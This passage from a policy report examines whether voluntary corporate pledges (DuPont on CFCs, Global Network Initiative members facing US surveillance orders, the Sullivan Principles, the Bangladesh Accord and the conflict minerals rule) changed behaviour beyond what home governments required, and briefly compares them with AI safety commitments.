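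These accounts are more compatible than they look. Technological power explains why DuPont's promise mattered to negotiators, but not why DuPont made it. Profit better explains the company's change in 1986, while science better explains the exact timing in 1988. Neither explanation works well without regulation. Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, called the problem a "chicken-and-egg situation" in which there could be no substitutes without regulation, while many people thought there could be no regulation without substitutes.

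### The users that set earlier dates

Some companies that bought CFCs promised to stop using them well before the law required it. In April 1988, 15 American makers of foam food containers agreed to switch by the end of that year. McDonald's and other chains had threatened to stop buying from them, and a substitute that did 95% less damage to ozone was already on sale for slightly more. The companies accounted for only about 2% of American CFC use. They made the pledge after meeting with the EPA and environmental groups, and Thomas praised it, so they were ahead of the law without opposing their government.

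In August 1989 AT&T, the telephone and electronics company, said it would halve its use of CFCs by 1991 and end it by 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Major Firms Agree to Cut or End Release of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*. Nissan set 1993 as the date for ending their use in its car air conditioners. In the same week General Motors promised only that its dealers would recycle the chemicals. AT&T met its target a year early, according to *Case Studies of Successful CFC Elimination*, which draws on EPA material.

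In electronics, the US government's purchasing rules lagged behind what its suppliers could do. The industry had insisted that it needed CFC-113, the solvent it used to clean circuit boards, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required suppliers to use CFC solvents. But in 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, showed that a naturally derived cleaner could replace CFC-113, and others changed their processes so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

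Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies moved much more slowly. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. They relied on the chemical industry for a replacement and had millions of existing machines to service. Electronics companies needed CFCs only during manufacture, which made it easier for them to promise an early phase-out date and meet it.

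### How long were firms ahead?

The US government mostly led its chemical industry before the treaty. DuPont then moved ahead for a period whose length depends on whose position counts as the government's:

| Who | First backed a full phase-out | Target date at that point |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | March 1988 | End of the century, if substitutes worked |
| Head of the EPA | September 1988 | None reported |
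| Hoechst | December 1988 | 1999 |
| European Community | March 1989 | End of the century |
| President George H. W. Bush | March 1989 | 2000, if safe substitutes were available |
| Members of the Montreal Protocol | May 1989, in a non-binding declaration; June 1990, in the treaty itself | 2000 |

DuPont was ahead of the EPA by about six months. Thomas's call for a full phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times described as a "major policy change" in *The Nation* (1988), did not immediately become White House policy. His successor, William Reilly, was still urging the White House to adopt that goal when European ministers agreed to their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*. DuPont was ahead of the president by about a year and ahead of the treaty's terms by a little over two. The disagreement was small, though, because American negotiators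 had considered cuts of up to 95% before DuPont promised any. The administration had not refused a phase-out, and nobody in it appears to have criticised DuPont for promising one.

DuPont did not consistently stay ahead of its government either. In January 1990 it told Congress that a July 1996 deadline would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a group that collects such industry warnings. In October 1991, after more bad news about the ozone layer, DuPont adopted 1996 as its target, according to the newspaper report *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Four months later, Bush moved the national deadline to the end of 1995.

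The government held DuPont back only once, in late 1993. In March of that year, the company had announced that it would stop making CFCs by the end of 1994, a year before the treaty's deadline. American carmakers warned that a shortage would make repairs expensive for the 140 million cars they had on the road with air conditioning that ran on CFCs. The Clinton administration, which Falkner says feared a backlash from voters, asked DuPont to continue for another year. DuPont had already invested over $500 million in alternatives, according to Supermarket News, but it agreed to make up to 84 million pounds in 1995, depending on customers' orders.

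## How did the Global Network Initiative cope when a home government broke its principles?

Internet companies could not refuse when the US government ordered them to hand over users' data and keep the orders secret, whereas DuPont had been free to refuse the Clinton administration's request to keep making CFCs. Several of these internet companies belonged to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Its member companies promise to protect their users' free expression and privacy when governments make demands.

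GNI grew out of a scandal over internet companies' conduct in China. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, recalled that trust between internet companies and human rights groups was at "an all-time low" in 2006 (EFF 2013). Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about a journalist, Shi Tao, which led to his arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, counts 22 founding members when GNI began in 2008. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the only companies among them.

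### What members promise

*The GNI Principles* tells companies that join the Global Network Initiative to obey the law wherever they operate and also to respect international human rights. Where the two conflict, a company must "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm and be able to demonstrate its efforts. As a commentary on FindLaw pointed out, the aim is to minimise censorship, not always to prevent it. A company that removes a post under a repressive law has therefore not necessarily broken the principles.

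The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* turns this into working rules. A company should:

- ask for demands in writing, with their legal basis and the name of the responsible official;
- interpret both the demand and the government's jurisdiction narrowly;
- seek changes to demands that look unlawful or too broad, and challenge some of them in court;
- tell users when it blocks content for a government, and on whose authority;
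- study the risks to users before it enters a difficult market, launches a product or buys another company.

Human Rights Watch (2014) described a case in which these rules worked. A government asked a company to block search results for a news story within its country. The company asked for the legal basis, received no answer, and left the results up.

The guidelines also forbid voluntary agreements that limit users' rights in ways the principles do not allow. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were GNI members when they signed the Christchurch Call, so they had to make sure the removals they promised there were compatible with their GNI commitments.

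### How an assessment works

A company assesses itself after a year of membership, and then an outsider assesses it every two to three years. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the current procedure:

1. The company chooses an assessor from a pool that GNI has accredited and trained, and negotiates the fee.
2. The company and the assessor agree on the cases to study, usually eight. GNI's non-company members can propose cases, and the assessor must explain why any of these did not make the list.
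3. The assessor examines internal documents, interviews staff and answers a set list of questions about the company's policies. The company may write the first draft of most of the report, which the assessor then verifies.
4. The company checks the draft twice and can take out confidential information.
5. A task force of GNI members reads the report on a secure website and questions the company and the assessor for at least an hour. It then votes on whether the company has made a "good faith effort" to follow the principles and is getting better at it.
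6. GNI's board, on which companies and non-companies both sit, makes the final decision.

The task force needs a two-thirds majority that includes at least half of each constituency. The company under assessment can't vote, but the rule appears to let the other companies block a negative finding at this stage if most of them oppose it.

A company may withhold material from its assessor because of a legal prohibition, lawyer-client privilege, its users' privacy, its contracts or commercial sensitivity. It must describe what it withheld as specifically as it can, and the assessor must state whether the remaining material was sufficient.

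GNI publishes the board's decision on each company and some general lessons, though a company can keep any non-public information out. The company must then report its own result to the public within six months. If the assessor finds a problem, the company must draw up a plan to correct it. The board can also put the company under special review for 120 days, or longer if necessary. Human Rights Watch notes that GNI can expel a company that fails to comply.

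The assessment mainly tests whether a company has suitable procedures and uses them. The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) says that the cases are not statistically representative and that the process "does not judge how a company handled any individual case". A company could pass even if it handled one of its eight cases badly.

### A friendly home government

Information Today reported that GNI's leaders insisted at the launch that the principles were not only about China. But the US government could easily support an initiative whose best-known cases involved other states. In January 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton praised GNI in a speech on internet freedom and urged American companies to challenge foreign governments' demands for censorship and surveillance.

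GNI's guidelines also treat the home government as a potential ally, advising members to discuss the principles with it, seek its support in carrying them out, and encourage it to raise them with other governments. Some of the other advice is of little use against a home government. A company can argue that a foreign ministry has no jurisdiction over data in California, or it can stay out of the foreign market. Neither defence works against the US government if the company's headquarters, staff and servers are in the United States.

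In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The documents revealed that the agency was collecting communications data in bulk and obtaining users' data from American internet companies under secret orders.

The US government had never signed GNI's principles, so strictly speaking it could not break them. But the principles state that governments should restrict privacy only when this is necessary and proportionate, and GNI concluded that mass collection had to end. The companies had promised to obey the law, so obeying a secret order did not in itself break their pledge. They had also promised to be able to demonstrate their efforts to protect users, which the orders made impossible.

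### Why EFF resigned

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) from the start, resigned on 10 October 2013 because companies were "unable even to talk about secret orders" from the US government. EFF was no longer willing to sign GNI members' joint statements, which drew on what companies told members in confidence about their products and procedures, when the companies might be hiding serious compromises. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith. It acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the government's interference and credited GNI with helping to make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance.

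EFF also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover the weaknesses that secret government programmes created. This is the more damaging criticism, because better auditors would not solve the problem. If a company refuses to show an auditor a contract, the auditor can report the omission. But a secrecy order may forbid the company to confirm that there is anything to withhold, so the auditor cannot tell how much is missing.

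The first full assessments, published three months later, supported EFF's point. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014) reported that all three companies were making good-faith efforts, but acknowledged that "it was not possible to assess" how they responded to American national security requests, because US law barred them from disclosing anything about these. The assessments therefore left out some of the most intrusive demands from the government with the most power over the companies.

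Yahoo's later experience suggests that such a test could miss a great deal. The company passed again in the second round of assessments. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software the year before to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. Yahoo called the article misleading and denied that the scanning it described existed on its systems. Outsiders could not determine who was right, and GNI's assessors would have been little better able to do so if a secrecy order applied.

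Human Rights Watch, which had a seat on GNI's board, stayed and proposed a partial solution: judging companies on conduct that outsiders could see, such as whether they fought excessive secrecy and overbroad requests, used technical means to secure their services, and lobbied to change surveillance law. The current assessment rules partly do this by suggesting case studies on companies' dealings with governments outside specific demands. The proposal makes it harder for a company to do nothing and blame secrecy. But it measures effort, and a company could campaign against surveillance in public while complying readily in private.

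### How members fought back

The member companies did several things Human Rights Watch wanted. Hickok, of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group that belongs to GNI, notes that Google had published figures on government requests since 2010. Microsoft issued two such reports in 2013, and Yahoo also began to publish them. The main omission was American national security orders, so Google, Microsoft and Yahoo asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that oversees national security surveillance, for permission to disclose how many they received.

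GNI and its members also lobbied for surveillance reform. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) welcomed a letter in which six companies, four of them GNI members, urged Senate leaders to reform surveillance. GNI wanted any new law to protect people worldwide, not just American citizens. Later that month, it joined companies and campaigners in an open letter to Congress that welcomed the USA FREEDOM Act, then a bill, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013). In January 2014, GNI asked the government to end the mass collection of metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when), protect the rights of non-Americans, and support strong encryption.

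The campaign won part of what it asked for. In January 2014 the Justice Department let companies publish the number of national security requests they received, in broad bands, and the companies dropped their case. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records but did much less for foreigners. Readers of transparency reports still could not learn what the orders required or whether a company had resisted them.

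GNI membership was probably not why the companies did all this. Eight large companies started a joint campaign for surveillance reform in December 2013, and only four of them were members. AOL, LinkedIn and Twitter signed the same reform principles without being members, though LinkedIn joined GNI later. All eight had customers abroad who might leave if they thought the NSA could access American services, so the companies also had a commercial reason to fight their government.

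### The results so far

GNI has completed four rounds of assessments:

| Round | Companies | Published finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | All making good-faith efforts |
| 2015/16 | Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Yahoo | All making good-faith efforts |
| 2018/19 | Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Verizon Media (which then owned Yahoo), Vodafone | Companies making progress |
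| 2021/22 | BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone, Yahoo | All making good-faith efforts |

In the second round, GNI called the companies "compliant", but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments* shows that this meant only that they were acting in good faith and improving. The list for the third round comes from the centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. For the fourth, assessors conducted 114 interviews and studied 88 cases. GNI's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) announced that all 11 companies had passed, each with recommendations.

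That makes 30 assessments without a published failure. Perhaps companies that agree to outside scrutiny are usually the conscientious ones. But the standard is also forgiving, because a company that starts badly can pass by improving. The results don't show which explanation is right.

Evidence that GNI membership changed what companies do is thin, and much of it comes from insiders. Human Rights Watch found that members had become "far more systematic and aggressive" in resisting censorship, but it helped to run the GNI. EFF's praise is more credible because it came in its resignation letter, but the letter credits "initiatives like the GNI" with greater awareness and does not separate their influence from that of bad publicity or the fear of regulation. A better test would compare members with similar non-members over time, starting before the members joined. The surveillance campaign allows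 a rough version of this comparison, and it showed no obvious difference between the two groups.

### Is the process too secretive?

In *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*, the digital rights group Access Now complained that companies had proposed the cases themselves, from a set only they could see, and had withheld material by claiming legal privilege and trade secrets. GNI did not publish its recommendations company by company, so outsiders could not check whether a particular company had followed the ones meant for it. It was also unclear what would happen to a company that ignored them. GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of lawyer-client privilege were among the obstacles its assessors had met.

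Two organisations left in 2016 over related concerns. *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accused the board of having "retreated" from checking whether companies met GNI's standards. It also objected that GNI had agreed on terms for admitting seven telecom companies before members agreed on what they could reasonably expect of a company under government pressure. In July, *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016) announced the departure of Human Rights in China, a founding member, and stressed the need for "meaningful compliance". The loss was awkward because GNI had begun with a Chinese journalist's arrest.

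When the Global Network Initiative (GNI) presented its second round of results, it answered that the process is "confidential by design". Confidentiality lets companies discuss sensitive demands with campaigners, investors and even competitors. GNI later added that too much disclosure could make it harder for members to keep resisting governments. This is a good reason to hide how a company stalled a particular ministry, but a poor one to hide the advice the company received on training its staff or notifying its users.

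GNI has since conceded some of the criticism. Alongside the second round of results, it published the first cases that named the companies involved. In the fourth round, 68 of the 88 cases were chosen in response to suggestions from non-company members, and the public report summarised the findings and recommendations for each company. These changes address much of Access Now's criticism of the choice of cases and the missing recommendations. GNI still has no power to release information concealed by secrecy orders.

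### GNI in 2026

GNI had 90 members in 38 countries by 2023 and more than 100 members by January 2025. This growth strained a small organisation. In 2016 the NYU center put its annual budget at "well under" $1 million, and GNI still relies on a law firm to check each assessment for antitrust problems for free. Aung says GNI has spread the fifth round of assessments over several periods, starting with three companies in late 2024, and will report the results in its annual reports for 2025 and 2026. The first of these reports came out on 4 November 2026, according to GNI's *News & Media Releases*.

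Some European governments now require part of what GNI asks companies to do voluntarily. Orange, a French company, was the first member to undergo a GNI assessment while subject to the country's "duty of vigilance" law, which obliges large companies to look for human rights risks in their operations and act on them.

The United States, by contrast, said in January 2026 that it would leave several bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Outlook Business' *Global Cooperation Remains Resilient Amid 'Most Uncertain Periods in Decades'* puts the total at 66 organisations. GNI is not an intergovernmental body, so the United States had no membership to give up. But American companies can expect less help with the government-to-government contacts that GNI's guidelines recommend.

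GNI also works on AI, leading a coalition called MAP-AI with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. In May 2026, according to the Global Network Initiative, the coalition called for "inclusive, rights-based" governance of AI ahead of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on the subject. Kratsios had criticised that dialogue by name in New Delhi three months earlier, so GNI was trying to influence a forum that its American members' government had rejected. In October, 80 organisations and individuals endorsed a MAP-AI open letter on human rights in AI governance. The Global Network Initiative's *News* describes them as civil society organisations, academics, technologists and experts, so the letter is not evidence that Google, Meta or Microsoft opposed Washington's position.

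## What do supply-chain codes show about pledges made without government support?

Codes on how companies treat workers and choose suppliers are a better place to look for evidence that a pledge changed something than the Global Network Initiative, whose assessors could not see secret government orders. Factory inspectors can check directly for hazards such as locked fire exits. Home governments' attitudes to three of these codes differed widely. The Reagan administration favoured the Sullivan Principles for American firms in South Africa, partly as an alternative to sanctions. No home government was a party to the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety. In 2017 the US securities regulator relaxed a rule on tracing minerals, so a company that kept up its checks did more than its government was prepared to enforce.

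### The Sullivan Principles

In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia who sat on the board of General Motors, issued a code for American companies in South Africa. Apartheid laws there separated the races and denied the Black majority the vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* reproduces the code. Companies agreed to desegregate their canteens, locker rooms and work areas, employ people fairly, and give equal pay for equal work. They also agreed to train nonwhite workers for skilled and supervisory jobs, promote more of them, and improve their lives outside work.

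Companies that signed the Sullivan Principles paid a fee and reported every year to the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which graded each one as making good progress, making progress or needing to become more active. The grades rested largely on what companies reported about themselves. The code itself carried no penalty, but a company with a poor grade risked losing shareholders, because investors targeted companies for divestment if they did not follow the principles, as Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* explains. That risk also gave managers a reason to concentrate on whatever the graders counted.

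The code reached few people. In *One Step--In the Wrong Direction*, Schmidt counted 144 signatories in October 1981, out of about 350 American companies in South Africa. They employed some 83,000 people of all races, roughly 1% of the country's workforce.

From 1981, President Reagan pursued "constructive engagement", using dialogue and trade to coax South Africa's white government towards reform. SMU's *Constructive Engagement and the Sullivan Principles* discusses the policy alongside Sullivan's code. The two were compatible because both assumed that American companies could do more good by staying. The administration wanted the code to remain voluntary, but Sullivan did not. Huber (1984), in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, made the conservative case against compulsion for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, and called the existing system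 a "bureaucratic quagmire".

Reagan made a partial concession in September 1985, when Congress was close to imposing sanctions. His Executive Order 12532 set out fair-employment principles much like Sullivan's and denied government export help to companies that had at least 25 employees in South Africa and did not follow the principles. In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto, imposing sanctions and requiring larger American employers in South Africa to apply a similar code. The pledge, which Reagan had approved of as a voluntary measure, had become law in under ten years.

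The code also grew more demanding. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* notes that the code did not originally require companies to recognise Black trade unions, a demand Sullivan added in 1984. That December the signatories unanimously agreed to lobby the South African government against apartheid. Elizabeth Clark, an executive at the drug company Upjohn who helped draft the new rule, told the Multinational Monitor that the "political atmosphere" had probably made it easier to accept. At the time, campaigners were pressing American investors to leave South Africa.

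In 1985 Sullivan gave South Africa two years to end apartheid. When the deadline passed, he announced that his code had failed, called on American companies to leave within nine months, and asked Reagan to break off diplomatic relations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, the administration disagreed, and a council of 104 chief executives whose companies had signed the principles sided with the administration over Sullivan.

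Ending apartheid was a very high standard by which to judge an employment code that covered 1% of workers. The code probably desegregated canteens and paid for training, but most of the evidence comes from the signatories' own reports. South Africa also reformed its labour laws from 1979, which made it easier for Black unions to win recognition, so some of the improvement in these workplaces would have happened anyway.

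### A contract between brands and unions

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The next month, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Bangladesh Accord, which covered fire safety and the soundness of factory buildings. *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes it as a five-year, legally binding agreement. Non-governmental organisations signed only as witnesses.

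Campaigners had been offering brands a similar agreement for some time. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that promotes garment workers' rights, the American retailer Gap helped to write an earlier memorandum but refused to sign it. In October 2012 Gap chose to monitor its factories itself. Only two companies, PVH from the United States and Tchibo from Germany, signed the memorandum, too few to bring it into force. After Rana Plaza, IndustriALL Global Union's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety released* (2013) listed 24 companies, nearly all European, that had agreed to join the Accord within three weeks of the disaster.

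Home governments supported better treatment of Bangladeshi workers. The United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences in June 2013 over its treatment of workers, and the European Union and the United States backed a separate compact with the Bangladeshi government on labour rights. But no government required brands to sign the Accord or supervised it.

The text of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety In Bangladesh* committed brands to "finance and implement" a safety programme covering all their suppliers in the country. It worked in five steps:

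1. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much it bought, towards a common inspectorate.
2. Engineers checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety, and the inspectorate published their reports.
3. The factory agreed to a plan of repairs with deadlines.
4. Brands had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable, for example by paying higher prices, arranging loans or contributing directly.
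5. If a factory still refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it after due warning.

The fourth step did not require a brand to pay every bill, and it left room for argument about what a factory could afford. But it addressed a weakness of ordinary factory audits, in which a buyer demands improvements while pressing the supplier for lower prices.

The parties to the Accord first took disputes to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Under the clause quoted by the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2013), the committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the award, so the unions could use that country's courts without needing its government to support the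 Accord.

### The North American alternative

Gap said it would join the Accord if the signatories changed the arbitration clause, which it feared would expose it to lawsuits in the United States. The signatories kept the clause. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart, Target and other retailers, mostly North American, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which grew to 29 members.

The Alliance used much the same technical standards as the Accord. It inspected factories, published its findings, trained workers, ran a helpline for them and suspended factories that did not make repairs. Members signed a five-year agreement with one another, but unions were not parties to it, so unions could not take a retailer to arbitration. Members' duty to help pay for repairs was also weaker than under the Accord and relied largely on access to loans.

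The Accord's first round of inspections, completed in 2014, found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories. When it handed over its work in 2020, the Accord had covered around 1,600 factories and recorded more than 90% of the hazards from the initial inspections as fixed. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018 and reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. It also reported that 428 factories had completed their original plans and that it had suspended 178.

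The Accord and the Alliance reported these percentages themselves, and the figures do not show that the two schemes did equally well. The schemes covered different mixes of factories, and the Alliance's average left out the poor performers it had suspended. Repairs were also uneven, since factories fixed exit doors and wiring long before they finished installing fire alarms or strengthening columns.

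About 1,500 factories that supplied neither scheme's members offer a rough comparison. Bangladesh's government inspected them with help from the International Labour Organization, and their repairs went much more slowly. These factories tended to be smaller and poorer, so buyers' pressure cannot explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it, because government inspectors, unlike buyers, could not withhold orders.

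### What the causal studies found

The strongest causal evidence covers one part of the Alliance's work, its enforcement of a Bangladeshi law requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Many of these committees existed only on paper. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial in 84 factories that supplied Alliance members. In a randomly chosen group, the Alliance made sure that the committees met, inspected the building and carried out their other legal duties. Compliance improved, and indicators of safety improved slightly, with no sign of harm to wages or productivity. Better-managed factories accounted for most of the gains.

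The trial shows that foreign buyers can make suppliers obey a local law that the state has neglected. It does not measure the effect of the Alliance's building inspections, because factories in both groups were already subject to them.

In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (2023), Bossavie, Cho and Heath used Bangladesh's labour surveys to compare workers across the garment industry with other workers before and after the Rana Plaza collapse. They found that conditions in the garment industry had improved. Their result combines the effects of the Accord, the Alliance, a higher minimum wage and buyers' new reluctance to use small subcontractors. No study could have randomly assigned factories to the Accord, because brands brought in all their suppliers at once.

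### The arbitration cases

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had failed to make their suppliers complete repairs on time or to help make the repairs affordable. The brands, whose names remained confidential, argued that the cases should not go ahead, but the tribunal disagreed in a ruling that became public in October 2017. Jenny Holdcroft of IndustriALL, in a report reposted by Socialism Or Your Money Back (2017), took the ruling as a warning that brands "cannot shirk their responsibilities to worker safety".

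Both brands settled within months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million going to repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a workers' support fund. The tribunal therefore never decided the hardest question in the contract, which was how much a brand had to contribute to a supplier's repairs.

The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* quotes three lawyers from Herbert Smith Freehills, who told companies considering the Accord's 2018 renewal to take note of its "potentially far-reaching impact". Few lawyers would have given such advice about the Paris Call. However, there were only two cases in five years, and most repairs were made without one.

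### The Accord's successors

The Accord's contract bound the brands, but its inspectors also needed permission to work in Bangladesh. Factory owners resented the inspectors, and in 2018 the country's High Court ordered the Accord to close its office. After a long dispute, a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners sit on its board with brands and unions, so the companies under inspection gained a say.

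Brands and unions signed a new agreement, the International Accord, in 2021 and renewed it in 2023. It keeps the brands' commitments legally binding, and the council carries out the work in Bangladesh. The programme expanded to Pakistan in 2023, and the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety* says it could extend to other countries. The Alliance has no comparable successor with public commitments, although some of its members continued to monitor factories through a private organisation, Nirapon.

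### Did companies keep checking their minerals?

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have long profited from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. In 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require publicly traded companies to report on their use of these minerals. Under the SEC's rule, a company that needs any of these minerals for its products must make a reasonable inquiry into where they came from. If they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must investigate its supply chain further and publish a conflict minerals report. The rule does not restrict whom a company may buy from.

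In 2014 an appeals court held that the SEC violated companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". After the final judgment in April 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against a company that skipped the detailed investigation and report. Michael Piwowar, the acting chairman, found it "difficult to conceive of a circumstance" that would justify enforcing those requirements. Companies still had to conduct the basic inquiry.

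Most companies kept filing the full report. A study of the filings made by July 2017, summarised by the law firm blog Cooley PubCo, identified only 125 companies that had dropped it since the previous year. Of these, 95 filed nothing and 30 filed only the short form. Apple was among the first large companies to publish a full report after the change (Nelson, 2017, *Apple conflict minerals report among first bellwether documents after new guidance*).

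That first year is weak evidence, because the announcement came less than two months before the filing deadline, when most of the work would have been done. Later years are a better test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the filings for a decade. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of its required reports, gives these figures:

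| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Share able to give a preliminary answer on origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% |

The number of filings fell most in 2017, but the decline had begun earlier and slowed afterwards. It fell by an average of 52 a year between 2014 and 2017, and by 32 a year over the next five years. SEC officials attributed the decline partly to mergers and to companies leaving the stock market. People in the industry thought some companies had also stopped filing because they no longer expected a penalty. The percentages come from samples of about 100 filings and can be wrong by up to 10 points, so small changes from year to year may only reflect sampling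 error.

Companies also kept making detailed investigations after the SEC stopped enforcing that requirement. In 2018, 94% of the companies required to make one reported doing so, according to GAO's review, cited in Cooley PubCo (2019). In 2023, an estimated 94% of all companies that filed had made one.

Companies may have kept reporting for several reasons. The staff announcement did not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the rule. Companies had already paid to set up their systems, and their customers kept sending them questionnaires about minerals. From 2021, a European Union law also required importers to check their sources. Company representatives told GAO that they planned to keep reporting much the same information despite the uncertainty, according to Cooley PubCo (2018). Because the underlying law never changed, this is only a partial case of firms going further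 than their government.

### What the checks found

The reports were numerous but often uninformative. Of the companies that made a detailed investigation in 2023, an estimated 62% still could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. Only 15% could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these reported that the minerals had not. A company that investigates properly complies with the rule even if it learns nothing.

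Of the companies that investigated, only 17% traced their minerals to the region in 2019, down from 35% the year before, and the SEC could not tell GAO why, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2020). By 2023 the share was back to about a third.

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It compared the areas most exposed to the rule with others between 2004 and 2022, allowing for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier fighting. Violence became more likely in exposed areas with small gold mines. Armed groups may have moved to gold because it is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods. The estimates may also include the effects of a mining ban that Congo's president imposed in September 2010, two months after Congress acted, because GAO defined the exposed areas partly by that ban.

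The rule's future is now uncertain. The 2017 relaxation was still in force when companies prepared their 2026 filings, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to repeal the requirement, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-June, according to WTFVote's *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports repeal, even though most affected companies have kept up their checks.

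In June the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cited GAO's findings on violence and an estimate that companies had spent $709 million trying to comply. They also argued that the rule had driven American firms out of central Africa and helped China. GAO's figures do not fit a general withdrawal. In 2015, 29% of companies reported that their minerals might have come from the region, and by 2023, 47% did. Better tracing could account for the increase, but many American companies evidently still buy minerals from the region, at least indirectly.

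### Why some codes led to repairs and others to reports

Home-government approval does not explain which codes worked. The Sullivan Principles had the strongest support from a home government, at least as a voluntary code, while the Bangladesh Accord had no formal support from any. Legal force is not enough to make a code work, since the minerals rule is federal law.

The more important difference is what had to happen after a problem was found. Under the Bangladesh Accord, a named factory had to repair a named fault by a set date or lose its customers. The minerals rule only requires a company that cannot trace its gold to report the problem. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework resembles the minerals rule. The promise not to deploy a model whose risks remain intolerable is closer to the Accord, although no union or other outsider can take an AI company to arbitration over it.

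The Alliance complicates the case for binding contracts. It reported about as many repairs as the Accord, even though unions could not enforce its members' promises. This suggests that inspections and the threat of lost orders prompted most of the repairs. But the Alliance's members had just refused to sign the stricter Accord and were under pressure to show that their own program was as good. Many factories also supplied both groups, so an Alliance factory might make repairs because the Accord required them. Without the Accord, the Alliance might have done much less.

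The buyers in Bangladesh also had an easier problem and more power to solve it. Clothing made up about 80% of the country's exports, and the two schemes included most of the large Western brands, so a factory that lost their approval had few other customers as large. American companies in South Africa employed too few people to have that kind of influence. In Congo, a smuggler can carry gold across a border and sell it in Dubai to a buyer who has made no pledge.

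## Who can enforce a pledge that the home government does not back?

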